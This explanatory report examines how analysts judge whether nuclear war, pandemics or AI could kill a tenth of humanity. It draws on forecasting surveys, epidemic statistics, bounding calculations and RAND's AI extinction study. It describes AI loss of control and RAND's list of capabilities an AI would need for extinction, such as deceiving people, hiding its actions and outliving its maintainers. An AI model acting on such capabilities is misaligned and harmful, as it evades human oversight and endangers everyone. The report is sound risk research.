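# Judging whether a route to killing a tenth of humanity is feasible

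## What does it mean to say that a route to killing a tenth of humanity is feasible?

Some research on global catastrophic risk examines feasibility, meaning whether a particular route, such as a nuclear war or a deliberately started pandemic, could kill a large part of the world's population, and whether any government, group, person or AI system could bring it about. The answers matter for how governments divide money between defences and for which abilities AI companies restrict in their models. They are hard to reach because nothing on this scale has happened in modern times, and hard to compare because researchers mean different things by "catastrophe" and "feasible".

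### The one-tenth threshold

Several forecasting studies set the threshold at the death, within five years, of more than 10% of the people alive. This report calls that the one-tenth threshold. The United Nations projects a world population of 8.30 billion for 1 July 2026, according to Statistics Times' *World population* (2026), which makes a tenth about 830 million people. The U.S. Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) gives 8.2 billion for the same month, a tenth of which is 820 million. No estimate of a catastrophe's death toll is precise enough for the difference of ten million to matter.

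The one-tenth threshold predates the five-year limit. *Global Catastrophic Risks 2016* (Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and colleagues, 2016), a report for the Swedish Global Challenges Foundation, described events that would kill "approximately a tenth of the world's population, or have a comparable impact", as quoted by ScienceAlert at the time. That wording has no time limit, and "comparable impact" could include almost anything bad enough. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, needed a stricter definition for its 2022 tournament, in which 169 forecasters gave probabilities for various disasters. Hadshar recounts in a post written with the institute that the tournament defined a catastrophe as more than 10% of humans dying within five years. The organisers did not ask about climate change because experts told them its effects would come too slowly to meet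 the five-year limit.

A definition of this kind also needs a rule for attributing deaths to a cause, since around 60 million people die in an ordinary year, or some 300 million over five years. For nuclear weapons, the organisers counted deaths from the explosions and from a nuclear winter (the cooling that smoke from burning cities might bring), provided the catastrophe would almost certainly not have happened without the weapons.

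Counting deaths is not quite the same as counting the people left. On the forecasting site Metaculus, Tamay (2018), in *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%*, asked about a fall in population over any five-year period. If the deaths come in a few weeks, the two measures nearly agree. If they come evenly over five years, births get in the way: at the 2026 growth rate of 0.83% a year, the population would otherwise have grown by about 4%, so a catastrophe would have to kill something like 14% of the starting population, well over a billion people, to leave it a tenth smaller. (Fewer births would lower that figure somewhat.)

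### Four claims behind one word

Someone who calls a route feasible may mean physical feasibility, that fire, weather, infection or hunger could kill 830 million people. Or they may mean that the technology it needs already exists. A stronger claim is organisational feasibility, meaning that a real actor could gather the people, skills and money the route requires, and keep them together and the plan secret for long enough. Some people use "feasible" to mean likely.

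The history of Moon landings shows how these differ. In 1900 a landing was physically possible, but nobody had a rocket that could leave the atmosphere. By 1969 a suitable rocket existed, but a university or a small country could not have built and flown one. The United States could, and in 1973 it still had spare rockets and trained crews. But a landing in 1974 was very unlikely because the government had cancelled the remaining flights.

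It took about seventy years and a workforce of several hundred thousand to get from "physics allows it" to "somebody can do it". A writer arguing about mass death can skip this gap by showing that an outcome breaks no law of nature and then writing as though a group of ten people could produce it. As the example also shows, organisational feasibility always depends on the actor and the date, so an analyst can't answer "Could anyone do this?" without specifying both.

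Likelihood depends on intent as well as ability. A government may for decades be able to cause a catastrophe and never choose to. In *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the research, ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025) expects groups that want a global catastrophe to be rare, though they have existed. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, for example, hoped to wipe out everyone except its own several thousand members. This is evidence of the cult's intent, but it doesn't show that the cult could have succeeded.

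### Pathways and actors

To test such claims, analysts break a route into a pathway, the chain of events that leads from an actor's intent, or from an accident, to the deaths. They can then check the evidence for each link. A story that sounds convincing as a whole may contain a link for which nobody has any evidence. Showing that one link fails rules out that version of the pathway, but if an actor can get around the obstacle by changing plans, there are other versions left to examine.

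The actor may be a state, a group, an individual or an AI system, and the number of steps in the route affects which of them deserves the most attention. *Who Should We Fear More* (2020), a paper on biological risk, shows this with a simple model in which actors must pass a number of independent steps, and powerful actors are few while weak ones are numerous. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose one strong actor has a 90% chance of passing each step, and a hundred weak actors each have a 50% chance. Over ten steps, the strong actor succeeds about 35% of the time. Each weak actor succeeds about once in a thousand tries, so the hundred together can expect only about 0.1 successes. With only two steps, the strong actor's chance rises to 81%, but the weak actors can expect 25 successes between them.

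The model's general result is similar. If an event happened, the likely perpetrator would be a powerful actor, even though weaker actors are more numerous, but *Who Should We Fear More* adds that weaker actors can quickly become the likelier perpetrators as the number of necessary steps falls. This depends on the steps being independent, and real steps often are not, because an organisation that is good at one difficult task tends to be good at the next. Still, it is a reason not to settle on one kind of actor before looking at the chain of steps. Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and the biosecurity researcher Cassidy Nelson think that many people have done that. Mauroni's *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech* quotes with approval their complaint that work on AI and biology concentrates on a lone terrorist with a virus and leaves states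 and terrorist groups "dangerously under-examined".

AI systems are hard to place in the list because they can play more than one role in a pathway. In some of the routes to catastrophe that ÓhÉigeartaigh reviews, AI is a tool that may make human warfare more destructive or speed up a dangerous science. The review also covers loss of control, where a very capable system pursues its own aims and treats human oversight as an obstacle. An analyst assessing a tool asks how much it adds to what its users could already do, but for a system acting alone, the question is whether it could do everything in the chain that people would otherwise do, including the physical work.

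### The basic sum

The usual way to turn a pathway into a number is to multiply three quantities:

expected deaths per year = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × deaths per success

Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, apply this formula to catastrophic terrorism and call its factors attempt rate, success rate and severity. They put no figures into it and judge only whether smaller wars and better AI would raise each factor. They warn that being confident a factor will rise doesn't mean it will rise by much. Used this way, the formula is mostly a checklist. It shows, for instance, that a new tool may lead to more attempts without making any of them deadlier.

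*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates the risk that an individual or a very small group starts an epidemic. Without further help from AI, the yearly chance of such an epidemic is about 0.15%, which already accounts for both the chance of an attempt and the chance that it succeeds. The central estimate for deaths in such an epidemic is 2.5 million. Multiplying the two gives 3,750 expected deaths a year. Righetti's own estimate is about 2,000, from a simulation that draws each factor from a range of values.

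That figure cannot say how likely a catastrophe is at the one-tenth threshold. An average of 2,000 deaths a year is what Righetti gets from rare epidemics that kill a few million people, but a one-in-415,000 yearly chance of 830 million deaths would produce exactly the same average. Righetti's range for deaths runs from 100,000 to 10 million, and the top of it is about an eightieth of the threshold. Anyone interested in the threshold itself has to change the last term:

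chance per year of crossing the threshold ≈ attempts per year × chance of success × chance that a success kills more than 830 million

In an invented case, there is one attempt every ten years, each attempt has a one-in-twenty chance of success, and each success has a one-in-fifty chance of killing a tenth of humanity. The chance of that many deaths is then one in 10,000 per year, or roughly 0.7% between now and 2100. If the last of the three figures were one in 5,000, the result would be a hundred times lower, even though attempts were just as frequent and succeeded just as often. The risk therefore depends heavily on a figure that Righetti's kind of estimate, though reasonable for its own purpose, does not provide.

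### Why findings about other death tolls do not carry over

Few studies use a tenth of humanity as their threshold. Some researchers ask about events that kill 100,000 people, which is less than an eight-thousandth of that number. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites a definition by Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković that sets the bar for a global catastrophe at 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage. Other researchers ask only about extinction.

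Experts' estimates of the risk from AI depend heavily on how large a disaster they are asked about. In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of AI experts how likely AI was to cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median answer was 62% (*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, 2026). For an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by the same year, the panel's median was 1% if AI progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. A newspaper could report either result as "experts on the risk of an AI disaster". Some panel members gave a reason for the gap besides the difference in scale. They expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into protective measures before any disaster killed a tenth of humanity.

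The threshold can also change how two dangers compare. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) collected guesses from participants at a conference in Oxford about disasters before 2100 at three levels of severity. The median guesses for nuclear wars and nuclear terrorism were 30% and 15% for at least a million deaths, 10% and 1% for a billion, and 1% and 0.03% for extinction. The survey was informal, but it makes sense that the ratio grows with severity. A terrorist group with one weapon might kill a million people, but to kill a billion it would have to set off something much larger than its own attack.

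Extinction differs from catastrophe in kind as well as in number. After the death of a tenth of humanity about 7.5 billion people would remain, roughly the world population of the mid-2010s. In the 2022 tournament extinction meant fewer than 5,000 survivors. A pathway that leads there has to reach people in every climate and on remote islands, and must defeat every attempt to hide or adapt, whereas a pathway to the one-tenth threshold could spare whole continents. Forecasters do not treat one as a scaled-up version of the other: the tournament's superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate short-range predictions, thought nuclear weapons likelier than AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100 and AI likelier to cause extinction, according to Hadshar. ("Existential catastrophe", a term that often appears beside these, is broader than extinction and takes in any permanent ruin of humanity's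 prospects.)

Some inferences from one death toll to another are safe. A route that could kill everyone within five years could also kill a tenth of humanity, and a route that cannot kill 100,000 people cannot kill 830 million. Published findings tend not to support either inference. Researchers have concluded that an attack with 100,000 deaths is possible or, in a RAND study of AI, that extinction is very hard to bring about, but neither conclusion settles whether a route could kill a tenth of humanity.

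### Two opposite doubts

Nuclear war and deliberate pandemics are useful to compare because the uncertainty lies in different parts of the estimate. The organisations that could fight a nuclear war already have staff, budgets and weapons, and they train for it. ÓhÉigeartaigh gives a count of about 12,500 warheads worldwide in 2023, more than 11,000 of them American or Russian. Scientists dispute how many people would die afterwards. One team, led by Lili Xia, estimated that famine could kill over 2 billion people after a war between India and Pakistan, and over 5 billion after one between Russia and the United States. Another, led by Jon Reisner, expects less smoke to form and spread, with milder effects. This dispute is wide enough to affect the answer, even though a war could kill hundreds of millions fewer people than Xia's lower figure and still cross the threshold.

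There is little doubt that disease can kill a tenth of humanity. The influenza of 1918 fell short of that, killing between 1% and 5% of the world's population by the estimates in ÓhÉigeartaigh, but older plagues may have passed it. A 2016 article in HuffPost estimates that the Black Death and the sixth-century Plague of Justinian each killed roughly one person in six. However, nobody planned those outbreaks, and they struck societies without modern medicine, so they don't show whether a state, a cult or a person with an AI model could cause that many deaths on purpose. As far as anyone outside secret programmes knows, no organisation stands ready to do so in the way that missile forces stand ready, and ÓhÉigeartaigh doesn't think robust probabilities can be given for an engineered extinction.

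## What can past pandemics, wars and famines tell us?

The plagues that may have killed a tenth of humanity happened centuries ago, and the figures for them are rough. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) lists 72 epidemics since 429 BC, with low and high death tolls and the world population at the time. For the Americas after 1492, *Earth system impacts of the European arrival and Great Dying* (Koch, Brierley and colleagues, 2019) combines 119 published estimates of regional populations. The newest figure for COVID-19 comes from WHO's *World health statistics 2026* and counts excess deaths, which are deaths above the number expected from earlier trends. The table adds commonly cited ranges for the Second World War and for the Chinese famine of 1959–61, probably the deadliest in any one country.

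| Event | Years | Deaths (millions) | Share of people then alive | Source for deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plague of Justinian | 541–542 | 25–100 | 12–47% | Cirillo and Taleb |
| Black Death | 1331–1353 | 75–200 | 19–51% | Cirillo and Taleb |
| Epidemics and conquest in the Americas | 1492–1600 | 39–72 | 8–16% | Koch and colleagues |
| Influenza | 1918–1920 | 17–100 | 1–5% | ÓhÉigeartaigh |
| Second World War | 1939–1945 | 60–85 | 3–4% | common estimates |
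| Chinese famine | 1959–1961 | 15–55 | 0.5–2% | common estimates |
| COVID-19 | 2020–2023 | 22 | 0.3% | WHO |

### Which events passed a tenth

The first three events each killed a tenth of humanity or close to it, but the deaths in the Americas were too spread out to meet the five-year limit. Koch and colleagues' central estimate is 54.5 million deaths there over roughly a century, about 90% of the population. Other scholars' estimates of the loss range from 31% to 96%. The worst single outbreaks there in Cirillo and Taleb's list, smallpox in Mexico in 1520 and a disease called cocoliztli in 1545–48, killed at most 8 million and 15 million people, or about 2% and 3% of humanity. The total grew so large because one disease followed another, and war, slavery and famine made the losses worse. If eight diseases in turn each kill 30% of the people who are left, only about 6% survive. The World's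 *European contact* calls the deaths in the Americas the largest mortality event in history relative to world population, which is hard to reconcile with the figures for the Black Death.

The Black Death probably crossed the threshold. Cirillo and Taleb's dates for it span 22 years, but most of the deaths in Europe came within about five. The usual estimate is that half of Europe's population died, some 50 million people, which alone would be 13% of humanity. Izdebski, Guzowski and colleagues (2022), in *Palaeoecological data indicates land-use changes across Europe linked to spatial heterogeneity*, doubt that the losses were so uniform. Historians base the estimate on a few well-documented places, many of them towns, but at least three-quarters of the people in every region lived in the countryside. Izdebski's team instead studied pollen from 261 lakes and wetlands, because if half the farm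 workers in a region die, fields revert to scrub and cereal pollen declines. Cereal pollen fell sharply in some of the 21 regions they studied, but held steady or rose in others. If Europe lost less than about 39% of its people, its deaths alone were less than a tenth of humanity, and whether the Black Death crossed the threshold depends on how many people died elsewhere in the same five years.

The case for the Plague of Justinian is weaker, even though its whole range lies above a tenth. Corral (2020) points out in *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics* that most of Cirillo and Taleb's entries come from a Wikipedia list of epidemics. Some historians also think the sixth-century toll was far lower.

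No event since then has come close to killing a tenth of humanity. To do so, the 1918 influenza would have had to kill nearly twice as many people as its highest estimated death toll, and COVID-19 about 35 times as many as it did. The Second World War killed less than 4% of humanity, although the great powers spent six years killing people on an industrial scale. Even recent death counts are uncertain. WHO estimates 22.1 million excess deaths during the COVID-19 pandemic, while countries reported 7.0 million deaths from the disease. Since a count from the 2020s can be off by a factor of three, the second digit of a medieval death toll deserves little trust.

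### Estimating rare extremes

Almost no recorded event has killed a tenth of humanity, so any estimate of how often such events happen has to extrapolate from smaller ones. That works badly when a few events account for most of the deaths, as in Cirillo and Taleb's list of epidemics, where the median death toll is 76,000 and the mean is 4.9 million. Statisticians call such distributions heavy-tailed. An extreme form is the power law, in which the chance that an event exceeds size *x* is proportional to *x*^(−α). The smaller α is, the more slowly that chance shrinks as *x* grows.

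Cirillo and Taleb fitted the epidemics with more than 200,000 deaths, about a third of the list, and their result corresponds to an α of about 0.62. This means an epidemic ten times larger is only about four times rarer. An α below 1 also implies an infinite average death toll, which is impossible for a finite population, so they transformed the data to cap deaths at 7.7 billion. They then estimated an average of 20.1 million deaths for epidemics above their cut-off, compared with 13.9 million from averaging the recorded cases. Their conclusion held when they randomly altered every death toll by up to 20% and, in a separate test, when they dropped up to seven epidemics at a time.

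Corral reanalysed the same 72 epidemics and found that a log-normal distribution, whose tail eventually thins out faster than any power law's, fits them just as well. Corral also ran Cirillo and Taleb's checks on artificial data generated from a log-normal, and the results looked like those for the real epidemics. The list also has gaps, which dropping entries can't repair. It has only one entry between 735 and 1485, the Black Death, and eleven from 2008 onwards. Corral found ten epidemics missing from the list, each with more than 10,000 deaths, in one history of epidemics in Spain.

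Under Corral's power-law fit, which starts at 33,000 deaths and has an α of 0.34, an epidemic that has already killed a million people has about a 10% chance of going on to kill 830 million, about a tenth of humanity. Cirillo and Taleb's fit gives about 2%, and Corral's log-normal fit gives 1.4%. At this size, the two papers' disagreement over whether to use a power law or a log-normal matters less than where the analyst decides the tail begins. None of these percentages is a forecast, because the fits mix medieval epidemics with modern ones.

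A power law has some theoretical support. A large epidemic provokes countermeasures, which push the number of people each case infects down towards one, and in simple models an epidemic in which that number stays near one produces a power-law tail. Corral finds this argument reasonable but doesn't accept it as a substitute for evidence.

Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, used a larger dataset of 395 epidemics between 1600 and 1945, of which 182 have known death tolls. They left out later epidemics and diseases that are still active, to study outbreaks that vaccines and effective treatments had not cut short. They measured each epidemic's intensity, the share of the world's population it killed per year, and again found a power-law tail, with an α of 0.71. The number of epidemics per year was much less stable than the shape of the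 tail and varied ninefold, so they kept the shape fixed and let the outbreak rate change. An epidemic as intense as the 1918 influenza would come about once in 91 years at the outbreak rate of that time, and once in 400 years at the rate of 2000–2019. Marani and colleagues think environmental change could, within decades, triple the current rate at which new diseases emerge, which would shorten the interval to 127 years.

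Marani and colleagues' figures put deaths from the 1918 influenza at 0.57% of humanity per year. A pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity in five years would have to kill 2% per year. Extending their curve that far gives one such pandemic in about 1,000 years, or one in about 3,000 years if all the deaths came within a single year. The chance of one by 2100 would then be roughly 2% to 7%. The true figure for natural pandemics is probably lower, because the curve describes a world without modern treatment and nobody knows whether it keeps its shape so far beyond 1918. Marani and colleagues cite modelling in which COVID-19, left to spread freely, would have killed up to eight times as many people in some countries. On the other hand, their dataset starts in 1600, so it leaves out both of the plagues that may have killed a tenth of humanity.

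### What eighty years without nuclear war can rule out

We can't fit a tail for nuclear war, because no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945 and no two states have ever fought each other with them. We can still learn something from a record of zero events, usually with the "rule of three".

Suppose the chance of a nuclear war is *p* in every year. The chance of getting through *n* years without one is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. The upper bound is the value of *p* at which so long a quiet spell would have had only a 5% chance of happening:

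(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. With 80 years, the 95% upper bound is 3/80, or 3.75% a year.

This is a ceiling, and the true rate may be far lower. The world would get through 80 years without a nuclear war 45% of the time if the yearly chance were 1%, and 92% of the time if it were 0.1%. The record is therefore only weak evidence for the lower rate over the higher. Yet the chance of at least one nuclear war by 2100 is 52% at a yearly rate of 1% and 7% at 0.1%. At the ceiling, it is 94%. These figures cover nuclear wars of any size. The chance of one that kills a tenth of humanity must be smaller, but we can't estimate how much smaller from the years without a nuclear war.

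The calculation assumes that the yearly chance stays the same, which is plainly false for nuclear war. The danger was higher during the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962 than in an ordinary month in the 1990s, and the number of nuclear-armed states has grown since. If the yearly chance varies, 3.75% is still roughly the ceiling on its average over the past 80 years, but next year's chance could be higher. The lack of a nuclear war in the 1970s therefore doesn't refute someone who thinks the world has become more dangerous since 2020.

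A short record with no attacks tells us almost nothing about the risk. For an attack that depends on a technology three years old, the approximation breaks down, and the exact upper bound is 63% a year. At the other extreme, one study that ÓhÉigeartaigh describes used the survival of the genus *Homo* to put the yearly risk of extinction from causes unrelated to human activity, such as asteroids, below one in 870,000. ÓhÉigeartaigh also cites a caution from the risk researcher Seth Baum that early humans did not depend on the fragile systems that keep modern societies going.

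### Would anyone be here to record the worst?

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that a long record without catastrophe is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because people can only study a history that they survived. If disasters wiped out all life on nine in ten of a thousand inhabited planets, historians on the hundred remaining planets would find no such disaster in their past. They would also find none if the disasters were a thousand times rarer. Estimates based on past frequencies will therefore be too low for any event that leaves no observers.

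Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, agrees that nobody could discover such an event in their own past but denies that this biases the estimates. One way to argue against the bias is to treat survival as evidence. In the dangerous version of the example, a planet had a 10% chance of lasting, and in the safe version it was almost certain to last. People who find their planet still inhabited should therefore favour the safe version by about ten to one. Philosophers compare this to a prisoner who faces a firing squad, hears the shots and is still alive. The prisoner could never have observed their own death, but still has good reason to suspect that the squad meant to miss.

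A defender of the anthropic shadow can answer that with enough planets there will be survivors somewhere, whatever the rate of catastrophes, so nobody should be surprised to be one of them. The strength of this answer depends on whether a person's own existence counts as something that might not have happened, which philosophers have not settled.

The anthropic shadow matters little for the one-tenth threshold, because a catastrophe of that size leaves nine people in ten alive, and some of them will record it. By the estimates of Xia's team, even a Russian–American war would leave up to about 3 billion people who knew it had happened. The lack of a nuclear war since 1945 is weak evidence that one is unlikely because 80 years is a short time, and the shadow weakens that evidence only a little further.

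A more ordinary kind of survivorship bias affects the historical record. In the Americas, epidemics often travelled ahead of the European explorers, so whole communities collapsed before anyone arrived who might have counted them. Uncounted deaths like these make the past look safer than it was. But small epidemics are also missing from the record, which makes a typical old epidemic look deadlier than it was. Only 2 of the 17 epidemics with fewer than 10,000 deaths in Cirillo and Taleb's list fall in its first half, the years before 1813, presumably because nobody recorded the others or the records are lost.

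### From natural events to deliberate ones

Natural pandemics are good evidence about what disease can do once it is spreading, because contagion, immunity, overwhelmed hospitals and frightened governments work in much the same way however an outbreak starts. But Corral argues that epidemics in the Middle Ages spread differently and met weaker countermeasures, so statistics from them have limited use today. The 90% population loss in the Americas took many diseases and a conquest, so it doesn't show what a single outbreak could do.

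The record is much worse evidence about how often people will try to cause a pandemic and how often they will succeed. The rate of natural pandemics depends on contact between people and animals, on trade and on hygiene. Attacks depend on people's decisions, so there is no reason for the two rates to be similar.

Natural pandemics could either understate or overstate the danger of a deliberate attack. Some researchers fear that biotechnology could produce agents more dangerous than any in nature, and a human attacker can change plans in response to defences. On the other hand, countless microbes have met countless hosts over thousands of years, yet perhaps only two pandemics have killed more than a tenth of humanity. An attacker gets very few tries, and may be caught or fail. The record of actual weapons programmes is a better guide to an attacker's chances than the record of plagues.

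With wars and man-made famines the gap is smaller, because people's decisions caused them. How often great powers have gone to war is a reasonable starting point for estimating how often they might do so again. The death tolls are a less reliable guide. The Second World War ended within days of the first use of nuclear weapons, so its 3–4% death toll comes almost entirely from older means of killing. The Chinese famine struck one country while harvests continued in others, whereas the famine deaths in Xia's estimates would follow from crop failures across much of the world at once.

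## How do analysts check a pathway's physical limits?

The historical record is little help in judging a route that nobody has tried, but physical limits can sometimes rule it out. In a bounding calculation, an analyst sets every uncertain quantity at the value most favourable to disaster and checks whether the resulting death toll still falls short of a tenth of humanity. If it does, the analyst can rule out the pathway without knowing the true values. Otherwise the calculation is inconclusive, because the true values may be far less favourable to disaster.

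About 16 earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more happen in an average year, and the deadliest on record, in the Chinese province of Shaanxi in 1556, killed about 830,000 people by the traditional count. If every large earthquake for five years killed that many, the total would be 66 million, and a tenth of humanity is more than 12 times that. The same kind of calculation fails to rule out lightning. There are roughly 1.4 billion flashes a year, so if each one killed somebody, lightning would kill 7 billion people in five years. It actually kills some thousands a year. Failing to rule lightning out is no evidence that it is dangerous, so it would be a mistake to report that lightning "could kill up to 7 billion".

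In symbols, suppose the death toll *D* is a product of several factors, and that factor *i* cannot exceed a ceiling *u*ᵢ. Then

*D* ≤ *u*₁ × *u*₂ × … × *u*ₙ

The inequality is reliable only if the ceilings are right and the product covers every way people might die. The earthquake calculation meets neither condition. A large earthquake under a modern city of 20 million could kill more people than the one in Shaanxi did, and the calculation ignores smaller earthquakes. Its conclusion still holds because a twelvefold margin leaves room for these errors.

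A real physical limit is useful to an analyst because it applies to everyone. An adaptive adversary, one who changes plans to get around obstacles, can find another supplier or accomplice but can't change how fast hot air loses heat. So an analyst who finds such a limit doesn't have to guess how clever a future AI system might be.

### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

The best-known bounding calculation comes from the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* recounts how the physicist Edward Teller reportedly calculated that the heat of a bomb might start runaway fusion in the air. Energy from the fusing nuclei would heat the air around them, and the burning would spread across the planet. Teller took the worry to Hans Bethe, who headed the project's theoretical division. Inside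 Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes Arthur Compton, another senior physicist on the project, who later recalled thinking it better to accept Nazi rule "than to run the chance of drawing the final curtain on mankind".

Bethe and others satisfied themselves that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere, and the first test went ahead in July 1945. The detailed argument that survives was written a year later, in Los Alamos report LA-602, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (1946), by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller.

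They reduced the question to an energy balance. Burning can spread only if each newly heated region of air gains energy from fusion faster than it loses it. The main loss is radiation, which electrons in a very hot gas give off whenever nuclei deflect them. Air is so transparent to this radiation that most of it escapes without keeping anything hot. The report therefore compares two rates:

safety factor = energy lost per second ÷ energy gained per second

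Above 1, the burning dies out.

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller deliberately exaggerated the danger wherever they were unsure. Nobody had measured how readily two nitrogen nuclei react, so they treated the whole cross-section of the nucleus as reactive. They assumed that every reaction released 17.7 million electronvolts, the yield of the most energetic reaction they thought could be common, and that the new particles would leave all this energy on the spot instead of carrying some of it away. They also checked whether hydrogen in steam from a heated ocean could add much to the nitrogen reactions, and concluded that it could not.

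Even so, losses exceeded gains at every temperature, but the safety factor shrank as the air got hotter, to about 1.6 at a little over 100 billion degrees, thousands of times hotter than the centre of the sun. No bomb then under consideration could heat enough air to that temperature. If one did, the electrons in a large enough fireball would also lose energy to passing light, a loss not included in the figure of 1.6.

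However, the report ends by acknowledging a "distant possibility" that the air could sustain "some other less simple mode of burning" than the one it had analysed. It adds that a reaction which stopped after a few hundred metres might still spread enough radioactive contamination to cause a worldwide catastrophe. It calls for further work because the argument was complicated and had no satisfactory experimental basis.

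*A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* nonetheless judges that the report refuted the possibility "fairly definitively". In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, of the Livermore laboratory, strengthened the case by calculating what it would take for a nuclear explosion to set the oceans burning. Seawater would need about twenty times its actual share of deuterium (heavy hydrogen), and the bomb would need a yield of 20 million megatons, some 400,000 times that of the largest ever tested. Working backwards like this is often more informative than a safety factor, because it shows how wrong the inputs would have to be for the catastrophe to be possible.

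A safety factor is not a probability, though people often want to convert it into one. Some accounts give the wartime estimate of the danger as three in a million. *A critical look* finds it hard to see how any meaningful calculation could have produced that number. It certainly doesn't come from the reasoning in LA-602, which compares losses with gains and gives no odds that the comparison is wrong. Three in a million is also not obviously small enough. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, it would mean about 7,000 expected deaths, not counting people who would have been born later.

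The same difficulty came up half a century later, when two groups of physicists assessed whether a new particle collider could destroy the Earth. They observed that cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the objects they strike, which puts an upper bound on the risk. According to *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, both groups at first suggested that these empirical bounds alone showed the experiments were safe. But whether a bound is low enough depends on what is at stake. A one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone alive in 2026 is equivalent to 8,300 expected deaths.

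### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Its designers expected about 6 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one component of the fuel would be practically inert. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, whose radio operator died that September.

Bravo's yield was 15 megatons, 2.5 times the predicted 6. That error is larger than the safety factor of 1.6 in LA-602, but the two numbers aren't comparable, because the prediction was a best estimate and LA-602 used deliberately pessimistic inputs to calculate 1.6. At temperatures a bomb could plausibly reach, the margin was much larger. Bravo's designers could have calculated an upper bound by assuming that all the fuel would react, and 15 megatons might then not have surprised them.

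They left out a reaction, and that kind of mistake should worry anyone who relies on a bounding calculation. Exaggerating the strength of every listed reaction gives no protection against one missing from the list, and the reservation in LA-602 about a less simple mode of burning concerns this problem. A margin of two or three is therefore weak protection in a field where experts have recently overlooked something important. A margin of a thousand is much better but still no guarantee. The chance that the whole argument is wrong, which analysts call model uncertainty, can be greater than any risk calculated from it.

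Independent evidence helps more than repeating the same calculation. There is plenty of such evidence on whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Weapon designers found that fusion is hard to start even in a device built for it, which makes it very unlikely that ordinary air would start fusing by accident. Hundreds of nuclear tests in the atmosphere then failed to ignite it. Most of the routes that worry people now lack comparable evidence because nobody can test them.

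### RAND's attempt to describe an extinction

The most prominent recent study of this kind is *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon of RAND, an American research organisation known for its Cold War work on nuclear strategy. Vermeer explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They reasoned that humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed to be wiped out. They then tried to disprove the hypothesis by examining three routes that people commonly regard as existential risks: nuclear weapons, pathogens, and deliberate changes to the climate. They asked only whether an AI system could succeed in killing everyone, not whether it would have that goal.

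The nuclear route comes closest to a classic bounding calculation. Vermeer supposes that an AI system could launch all of the world's 12,000 or more warheads. Even then, the explosions could not reach everyone directly, the fires would put up less ash than the asteroid impact that ended the dinosaurs, and there would be too few warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the study as finding "no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints to cause extinction".

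The team could not decide whether a pathogen was likely to cause human extinction, and did not rule it out. Vermeer notes that a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and that a few thousand could eventually restore the species. To leave only 5,000 survivors, a disease would have to kill about 99.99994% of people. Isolated communities were the main reason to doubt that any disease could kill that many.

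Analysts can set an upper limit on the damage from warheads by assuming that all of them explode, because the stock is fixed. This method is hard to apply to a disease because infections copy themselves, and thirty doublings turn one case into about a billion. Counting what exists at the start therefore doesn't give a useful limit. The surest limit left is the number of people the disease can reach, which may be nearly everyone.

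The team concluded that ordinary warming would not cause extinction, because people could move towards the poles. They called deliberate warming on a far greater scale "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", but admitted that it is unclear what part AI would play. On physical grounds, then, the team ruled out one of the three routes, left one undecided, and found the last possible. The doubt about that last route is whether any actor could carry it out unnoticed.

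Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon also listed four capabilities that an AI system would need, and concluded that without all four the attempt would fail:

- It would need the objective of causing extinction.
- It would have to control the physical systems that create the threat.
- It would have to persuade or deceive people into helping, and hide what it was doing for long enough.
- It would have to keep running after the people who maintain it were dead, because killing the last survivors would take further action.

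Vermeer thinks it plausible that someone could build a system with all four, perhaps without meaning to.

The study's finding on nuclear weapons depends on safeguards rather than a physical limit. The study concluded that AI could not cause the use of nuclear weapons "at present", because the systems that control them have strict safeguards. ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026) reports that the researchers expected this to change if governments brought AI into the chain of decisions or if a system gained unauthorised access. The number of warheads limits the damage regardless of the software, but the safeguards are those of 2025 and could change, so an assessment that relies on them needs a date and regular checking.

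### What the critics dispute

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on such dangers, objects in its reply, *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, that the study gives no reason why an advanced AI system should keep to three routes. To choose them, the RAND team had to guess what something much cleverer than themselves would do. This is a fair criticism of any claim about AI in general, because limits on three routes don't apply to the others. The RAND team partly concedes this. The Sociable quotes them as saying that a capable adversary might realistically use several methods together. Separate limits don't cover that case, since two disasters that could each kill at most 6% of humanity could together kill more than a tenth.

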